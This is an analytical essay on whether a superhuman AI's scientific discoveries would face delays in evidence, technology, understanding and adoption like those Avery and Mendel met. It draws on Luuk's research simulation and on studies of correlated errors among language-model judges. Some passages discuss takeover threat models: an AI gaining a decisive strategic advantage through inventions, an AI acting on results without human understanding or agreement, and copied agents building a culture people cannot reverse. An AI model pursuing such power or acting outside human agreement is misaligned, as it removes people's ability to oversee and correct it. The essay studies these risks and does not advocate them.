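# Whether a Superhuman AI's Discoveries Would Stall as Premature Human Discoveries Did

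## The argument that an AI's discoveries could come too early to matter

Some correct discoveries have no effect until years or decades later. Gregor Mendel worked out how pea plants inherit their traits in 1865, and biologists began to use his results 35 years later. A discovery is premature if it is correct but people at the time cannot connect it to accepted knowledge or cannot put it to use.

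The discoveries of a superhuman AI, meaning an AI that exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including research, might stall in the same way. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, points out that scenarios of AI catastrophe typically involve the system gaining power through an invention, such as advanced nanotechnology. An invention that went unused for three decades would give the AI no power during that time. Nor would such an AI quickly cure diseases if its medical discoveries went unused.

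### Stent's criterion

In 1972, the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent tried to give "ahead of its time" a definite meaning in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. He had a personal reason, because a reader had complained that the short history of molecular genetics he published some years before left out Oswald Avery, the bacteriologist whose laboratory identified DNA as the carrier of heredity in 1944. Stent admitted that he should have mentioned Avery, but not that the field had grown out of Avery's proof, because for years the proof had made little difference to what geneticists did. He called the proof premature, but saw that this explains nothing if "premature" only means that nobody built on the discovery.

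He therefore looked for a test that does not depend on hindsight. Under Stent's criterion, a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge, his name for what a scientific community generally accepts at a given time. A result can be true, well supported and widely discussed and still be premature.

False claims can fail to connect too, and Stent applied the criterion to some doubtful claims of his own day. In the 1960s experimental psychologists reported that they could train an animal, inject or feed an extract of its tissues to an untrained one, and so pass on the memory of the task. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check. Stent thought they had good reason, since nothing then known about the brain would have let them do anything with a positive result. (Those who did try found the experiments difficult to repeat.)

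Stent held more generally that scientists act reasonably when they ignore results of this kind. Hook, in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a volume of responses to Stent's article, explains that a community that followed up every unconnected claim would be overwhelmed by false leads. Stent's strongest support came from Michael Polanyi, whose own theory had been rejected. In 1914–16, Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, supported by strong experimental evidence. It conflicted with the new electrical picture of matter, and the leading authorities found it so ridiculous that Polanyi thought continuing to defend it would have ended his career. A new theory of molecular forces removed the conflict in the 1930s, but scientists did not rediscover his work until the 1950s. Polanyi nonetheless defended the people who had rejected him. He argued that research needs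 a shared view of the nature of things, and that scientists must set contrary evidence aside "in the hope that it will eventually turn out to be false or irrelevant".

The filter that Polanyi defended stops some truths along with the errors, and the people applying it cannot tell which are which at the time. If an AI's results went far beyond accepted knowledge, its best ones could look to scientists much like its mistakes.

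### Avery's result and its eight-year wait

Avery studied the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The dangerous "smooth" form has a capsule that shields it from the body's defences, and the "rough" form, which lacks the capsule, is harmless. In 1928 the British researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with dead smooth bacteria mixed with live rough ones. The mice died, and he recovered live smooth bacteria from their blood. Something in the dead cells had turned the harmless strain into the dangerous one, and the change was hereditary.

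Avery at first refused to believe this. After his own colleagues repeated it, his laboratory set out to find the substance responsible. *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation* (Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, 1944) reported that a highly purified extract produced the change in very small amounts. The case that the extract was DNA rested on several independent tests, which the philosopher Jacob Stegenga describes in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (2011). The extract's chemical composition was close to the theoretical values for DNA. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA did not affect its activity, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed it.

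Biologists thought DNA was a chain of four chemical units repeating in a fixed order, the same in every organism, as starch is the same whatever plant it comes from. A molecule that never varies cannot encode the differences between genes, so proteins, which vary enormously, seemed the obvious candidates for the genetic material. Rockefeller University's *In Celebration of the 50th Anniversary* (1994), a reprint of the paper with a new introduction, says that DNA was considered a "stupid molecule". Avery and his co-authors saw the problem, and wrote that if their results held up, DNA must have a specificity whose chemical basis nobody had yet determined.

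Six years later, at a symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, 20 eminent geneticists surveyed their field. By Stent's count, only one of them made more than a passing reference to Avery's discovery, and he doubted that the extract was pure DNA. H. J. Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, wrote about its nature but mentioned neither Avery nor DNA.

Two pieces of work ended the wait. By 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ from species to species, which ruled out the fixed repeating chain. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase followed a virus as it infected bacteria and found that at least 80 percent of its DNA entered the cell while at least 80 percent of its protein stayed outside. Within months biologists were speculating about a genetic code. The US National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* rates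 the Hershey–Chase experiment as less carefully designed and carried out than Avery's. It still convinced people who had doubted Avery's result, largely because their picture of DNA had changed in between. This is about as strong as historical evidence for Stent's account is likely to get.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who lived through the episode, did not accept this account. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), he answered another author's claim that geneticists had overlooked Avery, recalling that they knew the work so well that they often left out the reference. When he presented his own discovery of genetic recombination in bacteria in 1946, colleagues kept asking whether it was another case of Avery's transformation. He had also tried and failed to reproduce transformation in the mould *Neurospora*. Stegenga reports that Avery's paper was cited more than 300 times in its first decade.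 He thinks scientists interpreted the evidence in several defensible ways. For example, Alfred Mirsky, a colleague of Avery's at the Rockefeller Institute, argued that a trace of protein might have survived the purification, and the methods of the time could not quite exclude it.

Most of this is consistent with Stent's view. He claimed that geneticists could not do much with the discovery, not that they failed to notice it. Chargaff's response is harder for Stent to explain. Chargaff turned his laboratory over to nucleic acids because he had read the 1944 paper, and his measurements then overturned the belief that had kept Avery's result isolated. Avery's case is therefore good evidence for a delay of some years, but rather poor evidence that a premature result has no effect until other knowledge catches up.

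### The steps of absorption

Stent's criterion covers one obstacle, the missing logical connection, but a result can meet others. "Absorption" here means the four steps between having a result and its having effects.

Someone has to gather the evidence that the result is right, which can take a long time even when everyone understands the claim. Luuk notes that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Mirsky's objection to Avery concerned this step.

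An invention also needs complementary technologies, the other tools, materials and skills without which it does not work in practice, and somebody has to make it in quantity. The discovery that genes consist of DNA cured no one in 1944, and fifty years later the Rockefeller University reprint still listed gene therapy as a prospect.

Understanding, the step Stent described in which people fit a result into what they already accept, may become harder when machines produce the results. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement, warns that AI may produce discoveries faster than researchers can understand and audit the claims and assign responsibility for them. It adds that this mismatch already affects a whole research community in mathematics.

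The last step is adoption, when people agree to use the result and change what they do. Adoption can lag well behind understanding. According to Stegenga, leading textbooks in the late 1950s and early 1960s still described genes as proteins, or as compounds of protein and nucleic acid, years after James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

Uptake, the human part of absorption, consists of understanding and adoption. Some steps may also have an absorption limit, a point beyond which more intelligence alone does not shorten them.

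### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument is short:

1. A result has effects only after absorption.
2. Absorption depends on things outside the discoverer's mind, such as instruments, factories and other people.
3. A superhuman AI's results would lie further from accepted knowledge than any human's.
4. Therefore a superhuman AI's results would stall, as premature human discoveries did.

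Premise 1 is true by definition, at least if a step that someone finds a way around counts as completed. The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Luuk defends something close to it with the example of Archimedes, whom he considers Einstein's equal in conceptual power. Archimedes did not produce the theory of relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, the planetary observations of Brahe and Kepler, calculus, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light, and reasoning could not have replaced them. Luuk thinks a superhuman AI would likewise start with only the knowledge of its contemporaries, and that its knowledge of the physical world would then grow only as fast as experiments allowed. Since major breakthroughs take months to years, he expects any intelligence explosion to be slow. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the opposing belief, that thought alone is enough to make progress,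 "thinkism".

Luuk also built a simulation in which an artificial researcher looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses is worth testing, the chance that a pick is good is β + (1 − β)*r*. When good hypotheses are very rare, this chance is close to β, so a researcher with β = 0.9 is at most nine times as likely to pick a good one as a researcher with β = 0.1, however hard the problem. Choosing well does not shorten the tests. A perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units and 9.4 when each test took one, although the two problems also differed in other ways.

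These figures follow from Luuk's assumption that intelligence improves the choice of test but does not change how long the test takes, so they cannot support that assumption. He also presents the model as an illustration, not a description of real AI systems. His argument does not reach the fourth line above, because it concerns what an AI could discover, whereas the argument from prematurity assumes that the AI makes discoveries and concludes that they would not have an effect. The two arguments overlap at the evidence step, since Luuk does not count a hypothesis as knowledge until a test has decided it.

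Premise 3 is ambiguous. A result may be far from accepted knowledge because the reasoning that leads to it is very long, or because a step in that reasoning is missing. Avery's result was far in the second sense, because nobody in 1944, including Avery, could say how DNA might carry information. An AI that reasoned from accepted knowledge to a surprising conclusion would have all the steps and could share them. The premise is more convincing for results that the AI reached by experiment, or by reasoning too long for anyone to follow.

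The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 3 unless we assume that greater distance means longer delay. Three cases, with delays of eight years for Avery, 35 for Mendel and about as long for Polanyi, are too few to establish that.

Opponents of the argument have four replies. The AI could run the missing experiments itself, for example in automated laboratories. It could design and build the missing tools and factories. It could persuade people to adopt its discoveries. Or it could act on its results without anyone understanding them or agreeing to their use. Luuk discusses similar replies to all four, and he concedes the most where the AI's work is purely digital, because tests there can run at computer speed.

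### Why a delay would matter for power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 7*, led by KatjaGrace (2014), paraphrased it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Discoveries could give an AI or its developer such an advantage only if they took effect before rivals caught up, so every step in their absorption that the AI could not shorten would give rivals time. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such changes.

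## How an AI differs from a human discoverer who was ahead of the time

The argument from prematurity treats a superhuman AI as a human discoverer with a better mind. Luuk's comparison with Archimedes is the best test of this idea because it keeps the quality of the mind the same, which lets us examine what else a discovery needs.

### What Archimedes lacked

Archimedes approximated π with great precision, worked out the surface area and volume of the sphere, discovered the law of the lever and laid foundations for integral calculus. Luuk takes this to show that Archimedes was intelligent enough for relativity and for later mathematics such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but lacked knowledge that people accumulated only later. Luuk imagines a scale of knowledge from 0 in prehistory to 1000 at relativity, with Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Nobody, however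 intelligent, could have gone from 150 to 600 in one lifetime. Luuk thinks that, by the same reasoning, a superhuman AI could not deduce quantum field theory from classical mechanics without new evidence, or work out the structure of DNA from what people knew before X-ray crystallography.

The positions on the scale are only illustrative, but a single scale hides an important difference between discoveries that need observations and those that need only thinking. Archimedes could not have reasoned his way to the planetary positions that Brahe recorded, or to the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment. Algebraic notation and calculus, however, came from thinking, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs no observations. These were out of Archimedes' reach because they took many mathematicians many centuries of thinking. An AI that thinks much faster than a person, or runs as many copies,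 could do centuries of such work in a short time. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but adds that the search for proofs takes time too, and that a theorem gives nobody control over the physical world until somebody builds something with it.

An experiment at New York University Abu Dhabi provides similar evidence. *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, describes how three researchers gave an AI system data from the particle discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s, but none of the mathematical tools that physicists used at the time. The system found organising patterns that physicists had taken decades to identify, but it could not have done so without the data. However, the researchers knew in advance that these data contained a pattern, which nobody knows about the data on an open problem.

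Einstein needed few observations to develop general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, describes the evidence Einstein had when he began to extend relativity to gravity in 1907. Astronomers had little reason to doubt Newton's theory. Its one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which they blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, likewise point out that Einstein started from principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, rather than from data about Mercury. He looked for a theory that satisfied those principles and only then turned to observation.

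Still, Einstein had a few experimental results to work from that Archimedes lacked. He had Maxwell's equations, which condensed decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism, and the Michelson–Morley result. He also had measurements by the physicist Loránd Eötvös, accurate to about one part in a billion, showing that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on.

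Einstein spent much of the time between 1907 and 1915 reasoning, and lost some of it to a mistake. Zahavy recounts that by early 1913 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, had found a quantity almost identical to the one in the final equations. Grossmann rejected it because he wrongly thought it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak, and he and Einstein took two more years to find the error. A better reasoner might have saved most of that time, and Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

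He doubts that a language model could come up with the assumptions. His doubt is about how close we are to superhuman AI, since an AI that could not choose good principles would not exceed the best human researchers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, a test that Shalyt and colleagues describe.

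Such tests are hard to run fairly, because a model may remember the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a language model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival accounts of some evidence was the radical reinterpretation. The model was right 87 percent of the time when it saw the real names of the historical cases and 48 percent when the researchers replaced them, where guessing would give 50. Relativity was the only case it still got right every time, because the theory's characteristic formula identifies it. The model was small by current standards, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what an AI could do. But a claim that an AI has re-derived relativity needs proof that the system had not read about it.

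Einstein also needed observation to show that his theory was true. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, explains that a mathematically consistent theory can describe a coherent universe that is not ours. General relativity gave the right figure for Mercury's anomalous precession, 43 arcseconds per century, but astronomers already had that number. The stronger test was its prediction that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian estimate, which Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked during the solar eclipse of 1919. With unlimited time, Archimedes might have invented the geometry of curved space, but nothing he could observe would have shown that he lived in one.

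Unlike Archimedes, an AI built today would start with nearly everything that people have published, including measurements that no single person has read side by side. Where those measurements already contain the answer, the Archimedes argument does not apply. Luuk treats this as a separate case, and concedes that the AI would then be limited by whether it has the control to act on discoveries, rather than by its ability to make them. His argument is strong only for questions whose answers depend on something nobody has measured.

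### Missing observations and long chains

Stent's criterion requires simple logical steps connecting a result to accepted knowledge. An AI's result could lack them because the chain of steps is missing an observation, or because the chain is complete but too long or difficult for people to follow.

Quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory, is an example of an incomplete chain. Physicists already have elaborate candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the evidence to choose between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added another in an 83-page preprint, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), he claims finite answers for calculations that normally give infinities, and his model reproduces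 the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt. Even if a far better AI wrote a far better theory with no mistakes, physicists would still need an observation to tell them whether it was true.

An AI can shorten the wait for evidence but not end it, because reasoning cannot replace measurement. It can work out which observation would settle the question and what the result should be, as Einstein did for the bending of starlight. Avery could not do this, because he did not know what to look for in DNA. An AI could also make some measurements itself. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment at Yale in which Anthropic's model Claude controls the laser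 pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collects the data, producing in one night what would take people about a week.

Long chains are different, because the AI already has every step. What counts as "simple" in Stent's sense depends on the reader, and a step too large for people may break down into smaller ones they can manage. In an example from Shalyt and colleagues, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. The construction was opaque at first, but people then took it apart, put it into geometric terms they could understand, and generalised it. The physicist Mario Krenn, quoted in 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He would find that unacceptable, and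 thinks the remedy is tools that split such solutions into manageable pieces, which may well be neural networks themselves.

People still need time to follow a long chain of reasoning. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a trial in which a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude to choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. They had a draft within hours, but people spent weeks checking it. Such checking can be worthwhile. When an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, some of its answers contradicted those of the experts, who rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors in some of them.

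Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI discoveries might rest on new kinds of mathematics that the AI could pass on to other AI systems but could not explain to people. This would be harder to deal with. Such a result would be premature for humans even if it were ordinary knowledge among AI systems. Nobody has a clear example yet, and in the Jacobian case people could understand the result.

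### Why human ideas need a community

A human discoverer also depends on other people to preserve an idea. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the general case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), and *Limits to Learning*, an online essay, applies it to AI. On this account of cumulative culture, people do remarkable things mainly by copying what others have worked out. Each generation adds a little, and a skill that nobody learns disappears with the person who had it. Arctic explorers starved because they had not learned from the Inuit how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothing. Roman numerals dominated Europe for more than a thousand years, although they are cumbersome for arithmetic and have no zero. The better system reached Europe through Latin translations of Arabic texts.

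The history of numerals is a problem for the claim that Archimedes lacked only time to think. If generations of intelligent Romans never found a better way to write numbers, perhaps people can't find a good notation by reasoning alone. According to the essay, useful ideas are hard to find even when they are simple, because most new ideas fail and people have to try them to find out which. This seems right, but someone can try a notation on paper or in a computer without waiting for anything in the physical world. A fast AI could try and reject a great many notations in the time medieval Europe took to adopt one improvement.

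The essay goes further and treats Einstein as almost interchangeable. It argues that his culture already contained Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson–Morley result, and that his brain happened to be where they combined. One reader replied that Einstein certainly could not have made his discoveries a thousand years earlier, but that not just any educated contemporary could have made them either. The essay and the reader can both be right, since the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations of general relativity in November 1915, although Einstein had already settled on the principles by then.

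Henrich's account helps to explain why premature human discoveries stalled. Mendel died in 1884, sixteen years before biologists took up his work. The journal preserved his results, but nobody extended them during those years. Polanyi lived to see his theory accepted, but he had stopped defending it in order to protect his career.

An AI with many copies can store every result and every failed attempt. A person takes years to pass on a skill, but copying a trained model passes on everything it has learned at once. If a result looks unpromising to everyone else, a thousand copies can go on developing it, because they don't need colleagues' approval to keep working. They do need computing time, which the machines' owners can refuse.

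A modest version of this already exists. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes systems such as Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in which several AI agents, supervised by human experts, propose hypotheses, criticise one another's work and revise it. *Limits to Learning* takes the idea much further. It holds that no single AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity, but that a large population of copied agents running part of the economy could develop a culture of its own that people could not easily reverse. Even that culture would advance by trial and error. The copies could replace the colleagues who read, remember and extend a result, but they would still have to learn by experiment how the world behaves.

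### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Colleagues also catch mistakes, and copies of one AI are a poor substitute for them because the copies share the same training and may well make the same mistake. If ten people check a result independently and agree, their agreement is strong evidence, because they are unlikely to have all made the same error.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters when language models act as judges and decide which of two answers is better. Let *ρ* be the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then *n* judges carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

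*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges based on freely downloadable models had a *ρ* of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent. But their *ρ* was 0.56, so they counted as about 1.4. Adding judges would hardly help, because the formula approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows. Even a million judges with a *ρ* of 0.56 would count as fewer than two.

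Copies of one model are probably worse at checking each other than different models are. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only about a tenth as much as an independent judge would have. Repeated runs of a single model are even more like copies. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined such runs for five models on two benchmarks. When the runs agreed on a wrong answer, the model's fixed preference for particular answers was enough to explain the agreement, so asking again mostly brings out the same preference.

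All this evidence comes from test questions and comparisons of answers, which are very different from scientific discovery. A superhuman AI would presumably make fewer errors, but they would not necessarily be more independent of other models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across hundreds of models, pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

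A developer could try to make the copies less alike. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but its majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone. In the theoretical model in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus also becomes more reliable as errors become less correlated, but some mistakes remain that every model shares, and voting cannot detect them.

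A more promising use of many copies is to generate rival hypotheses instead of votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that the group contained. A population of copies could be useful in the same way, provided that something other than their agreement decides between their hypotheses. In mathematics a proof can do that, but most other questions take an experiment.

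Human scientists can also agree with each other and be wrong. Nearly all biologists in 1944 held the same mistaken view of DNA, which Chargaff's measurements later corrected. Copies of an AI would need the same kind of correction, perhaps more often, because human scientists differ in their training and have rivals who want to prove them wrong.

### How far ahead the AI would be

Whether an AI's results would be premature also depends on how its abilities grow. If they grow in small steps, each new result goes only a little beyond earlier ones that people have had time to absorb. Geneticists accepted the Hershey–Chase experiment quickly in 1952 because Chargaff's work had prepared them for it. A gradually improving AI's earlier results might likewise prepare people for its later ones.

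AI progress so far has been fast but fairly continuous. Jedlička reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has grown roughly exponentially. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, leading models often scored below 10 percent in early 2025, and their successors have passed 40 percent. He says nobody knows whether this pace will continue.

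Small steps keep an AI's results close to accepted knowledge only if scientists keep up. Suppose an AI takes ten steps a year and scientists absorb four. No single step is difficult, but after five years the newest result is thirty steps ahead of what they have absorbed. Gradual growth in ability can therefore leave the same gap as a sudden leap, unless scientists also start absorbing results faster.

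Some writers expect a sudden leap in AI ability. Luuk quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff, a rise to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, and a similar premise from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who allows weeks or less. Such a leap would immediately open a wide gap between the AI and human researchers, and the AI's first published result might depend on hundreds of others that nobody had seen.

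*Limits to Learning* cites AlphaGo Zero as an example of a sudden leap in ability. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it surpassed centuries of human experience within days because every game gave it new data. Outside such games, a leap in ability brings no new observations, so the AI would at first have the same measurements as everyone else. It would have an enormous lead in mathematics and wherever existing data held the answer. Elsewhere it would have many excellent theories that still needed testing.

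When many steps separate an AI's discovery from accepted knowledge, the AI could also make the gap easier to close by publishing its results in order, starting with those nearest to what people already accept. People would still need time to work through them. Mendel and Avery could not publish this way, because neither of them had the missing steps.

The table compares the two kinds of discoverer at each step of absorption.

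| Step of absorption | Lone human discoverer | AI with many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Often waits for others to make the missing measurement, as Avery waited for Chargaff | Can specify the measurement and already runs some experiments, as in the Yale case that The News International describes; agreement among copies cannot replace the result |
| Complementary technologies and production | Depends on other people's tools, skills and factories, and may not live to see them | Can design many tools in parallel and does not die waiting; still needs people or machines to build them |
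| Understanding | Has to explain the result to colleagues, who may ignore it for decades | Copies share the result at once; people need a long chain in short steps, and time to check it |
| Adoption | Can use the result alone, but needs others for any wider effect | Copies can use it together in their own work; other people still decide whether to use it in theirs |

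## Whether the AI could get the missing evidence itself

An AI that knows which measurement it needs still has to get it. How long that takes depends on how many tests the question requires, how many of them must wait for an earlier result, and how long each test runs. Greater intelligence should reduce the number of tests, but writers on superhuman AI disagree about by how much, and about whether an AI could also shorten the tests themselves.

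### How much evidence reasoning can replace

Kelly wrote his essay "Thinkism" in 2008 in answer to people who expected a superhuman AI to end ageing and disease soon after it appeared. He argued that no intelligence could find out how the human body works, or why cells age, just by reading all the published research and thinking about it. Much of the answer is not in the literature, and finding it requires experiments on living cells and people, which age at their own pace.

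The usual reply is that a better reasoner learns more from each observation and so needs fewer of them. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008), in which humanity has an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that people eventually recognise as pictures from another world. The pictures arrive years apart, and in the time between them people work out a good deal of that world's physics from very little data. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence watching us would be in their position. He claims that one connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

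The pseudonymous physicist titotal rejected this claim in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). Constant downward acceleration is the simplest explanation that fits three frames of a falling apple. General relativity predicts almost exactly the same motion, since its correction to Newton at the Earth's surface is less than one part in a billion. That is far too small for a webcam to record, so the frames give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory.

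Yudkowsky and titotal could both be right. Yudkowsky claims that the AI would think of the theory, and titotal objects that it could not know the theory was true.

Luuk discusses a more moderate claim from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that such an AI could infer a great deal from meagre evidence. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 possible explanations is right. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average, while someone who can design yes-or-no tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations will need ten. If all the explanations start out equally likely, ten is the minimum, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the list. The AI could use fewer tests only if existing knowledge made some explanations likelier than others, or if the tests had more than two possible results. Tests that halve the list are also often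 unavailable.

Research on proteins shows how much laboratory work existing data can save. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. They add that laboratory measurements also reveal properties that drug designers need and AlphaFold does not supply. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it replaced further experiments of a familiar kind. Its success is weaker evidence that an AI could skip the first experiments in a field where nobody has measured anything.

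Reasoning without new data can also stop making progress. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a test in which Pal and colleagues let an AI system build a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network any further from its starting point, although the system kept finding links between existing concepts. The behavior of one current system is weak evidence about a superhuman one, but it fits Kelly's picture. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that at some point an experiment is worth more than another round of thought.

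### What it is worth to choose experiments well

Luuk's simulation comes with a formula for how much a more intelligent researcher gains. Let *a* be the stronger researcher's β, the probability of picking the best hypothesis instead of a random one, and *b* the weaker researcher's. If *r* is the share of hypotheses that are productive, the stronger researcher finds the next productive one faster by a factor of

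*M* = (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, *M* is 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, if half the hypotheses are productive. Skill adds little in that case because random picks already succeed half the time. If one in ten is productive, *M* is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. As productive hypotheses become rarer, *M* approaches 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

The simulation tests whether this holds when the pool of hypotheses changes as research goes on. Each run has 100 real hypotheses, some of which the researcher can test only after confirming others. In most scenarios Luuk also adds useless hypotheses, which can never lead to a gain. A run's time is how long the researcher takes to make every gain within reach. The table gives averages over 100 runs for each of four scenarios, with time measured in units of one test at computer speed.

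| Scenario in Luuk | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time per test | Time, *b* = 0.1 | Time, *a* = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little left to find, easy search | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Little left to find, hard search | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Much left to find, digital tests | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Much left to find, physical tests | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

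The speed-up is below 9 in every scenario, and it is largest where the search is hard. In the two scenarios with little left to find, a harder search slows the weaker researcher more than fourfold and hardly affects the stronger one. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are useless, and in the physical world such problems also tend to need slow experiments. An AI could therefore be nine times as fast as its rivals and still take years.

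The dilemma is real, but the ceiling of nine depends on the assumption that the weaker researcher picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, and nobody has measured how often scientists do. When Luuk tried a weaker researcher with *b* = 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the measured speed-up with physical tests was 55. If human scientists choose their experiments badly, a superhuman AI could have a much larger advantage than the table shows. A perfect chooser was at most 1.12 times as fast as one with *a* = 0.9, so there is almost nothing to gain from improving beyond that level.

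Luuk lists several things that the simulation leaves out, including the reuse of earlier results and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The simulated researcher needs some results before it can test others, but confirming one hypothesis doesn't help it judge which others are likely to be true. In real research it often does, as when Chargaff's measurements gave biologists reason to take a whole family of ideas about DNA more seriously. The simulated researcher also can't settle a question by deriving the answer from what it already knows, which an AI could presumably do for many questions where the data exist. Both omissions make the simulated AI slower than a real one might be.

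The simulation also fixes the time per test, which Luuk calls its strongest structural commitment. A superhuman AI might invent a faster test, or an instrument that shows directly what researchers previously had to infer. Luuk answers that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which someone must check against known cases at the old, slow speed. This is true of the method's first use, but he accepts that later tests could be much faster and that the simulation does not capture this.

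He is less persuasive about how much a single test can reveal. Each test in the simulation gives a yes or no answer about one hypothesis. Luuk thinks richer results would change the total only by a constant factor, since a perfect chooser already wastes no tests. But even a perfect chooser needs one test for each fact, whereas a laboratory that sequences a genome learns thousands of facts in one experiment.

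The simulated researcher also runs its tests one after another. With physical tests, the perfect chooser's 902 time units amount to about nine tests in a row. An AI with many laboratories could run independent tests at the same time and wait only for those that depend on earlier results. If the longest chain of dependent tests were four, it would finish in about 400 units. Luuk replies that parallel work widens the search without removing the wait for decisive tests. That is correct, so the minimum research time depends on the longest chain of dependent tests and how long each test takes. The formula for *M* leaves out both.

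### Time that cannot be compressed

Some tests take a fixed time because the thing under study does. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a simple formula to estimate what this does to a research project:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

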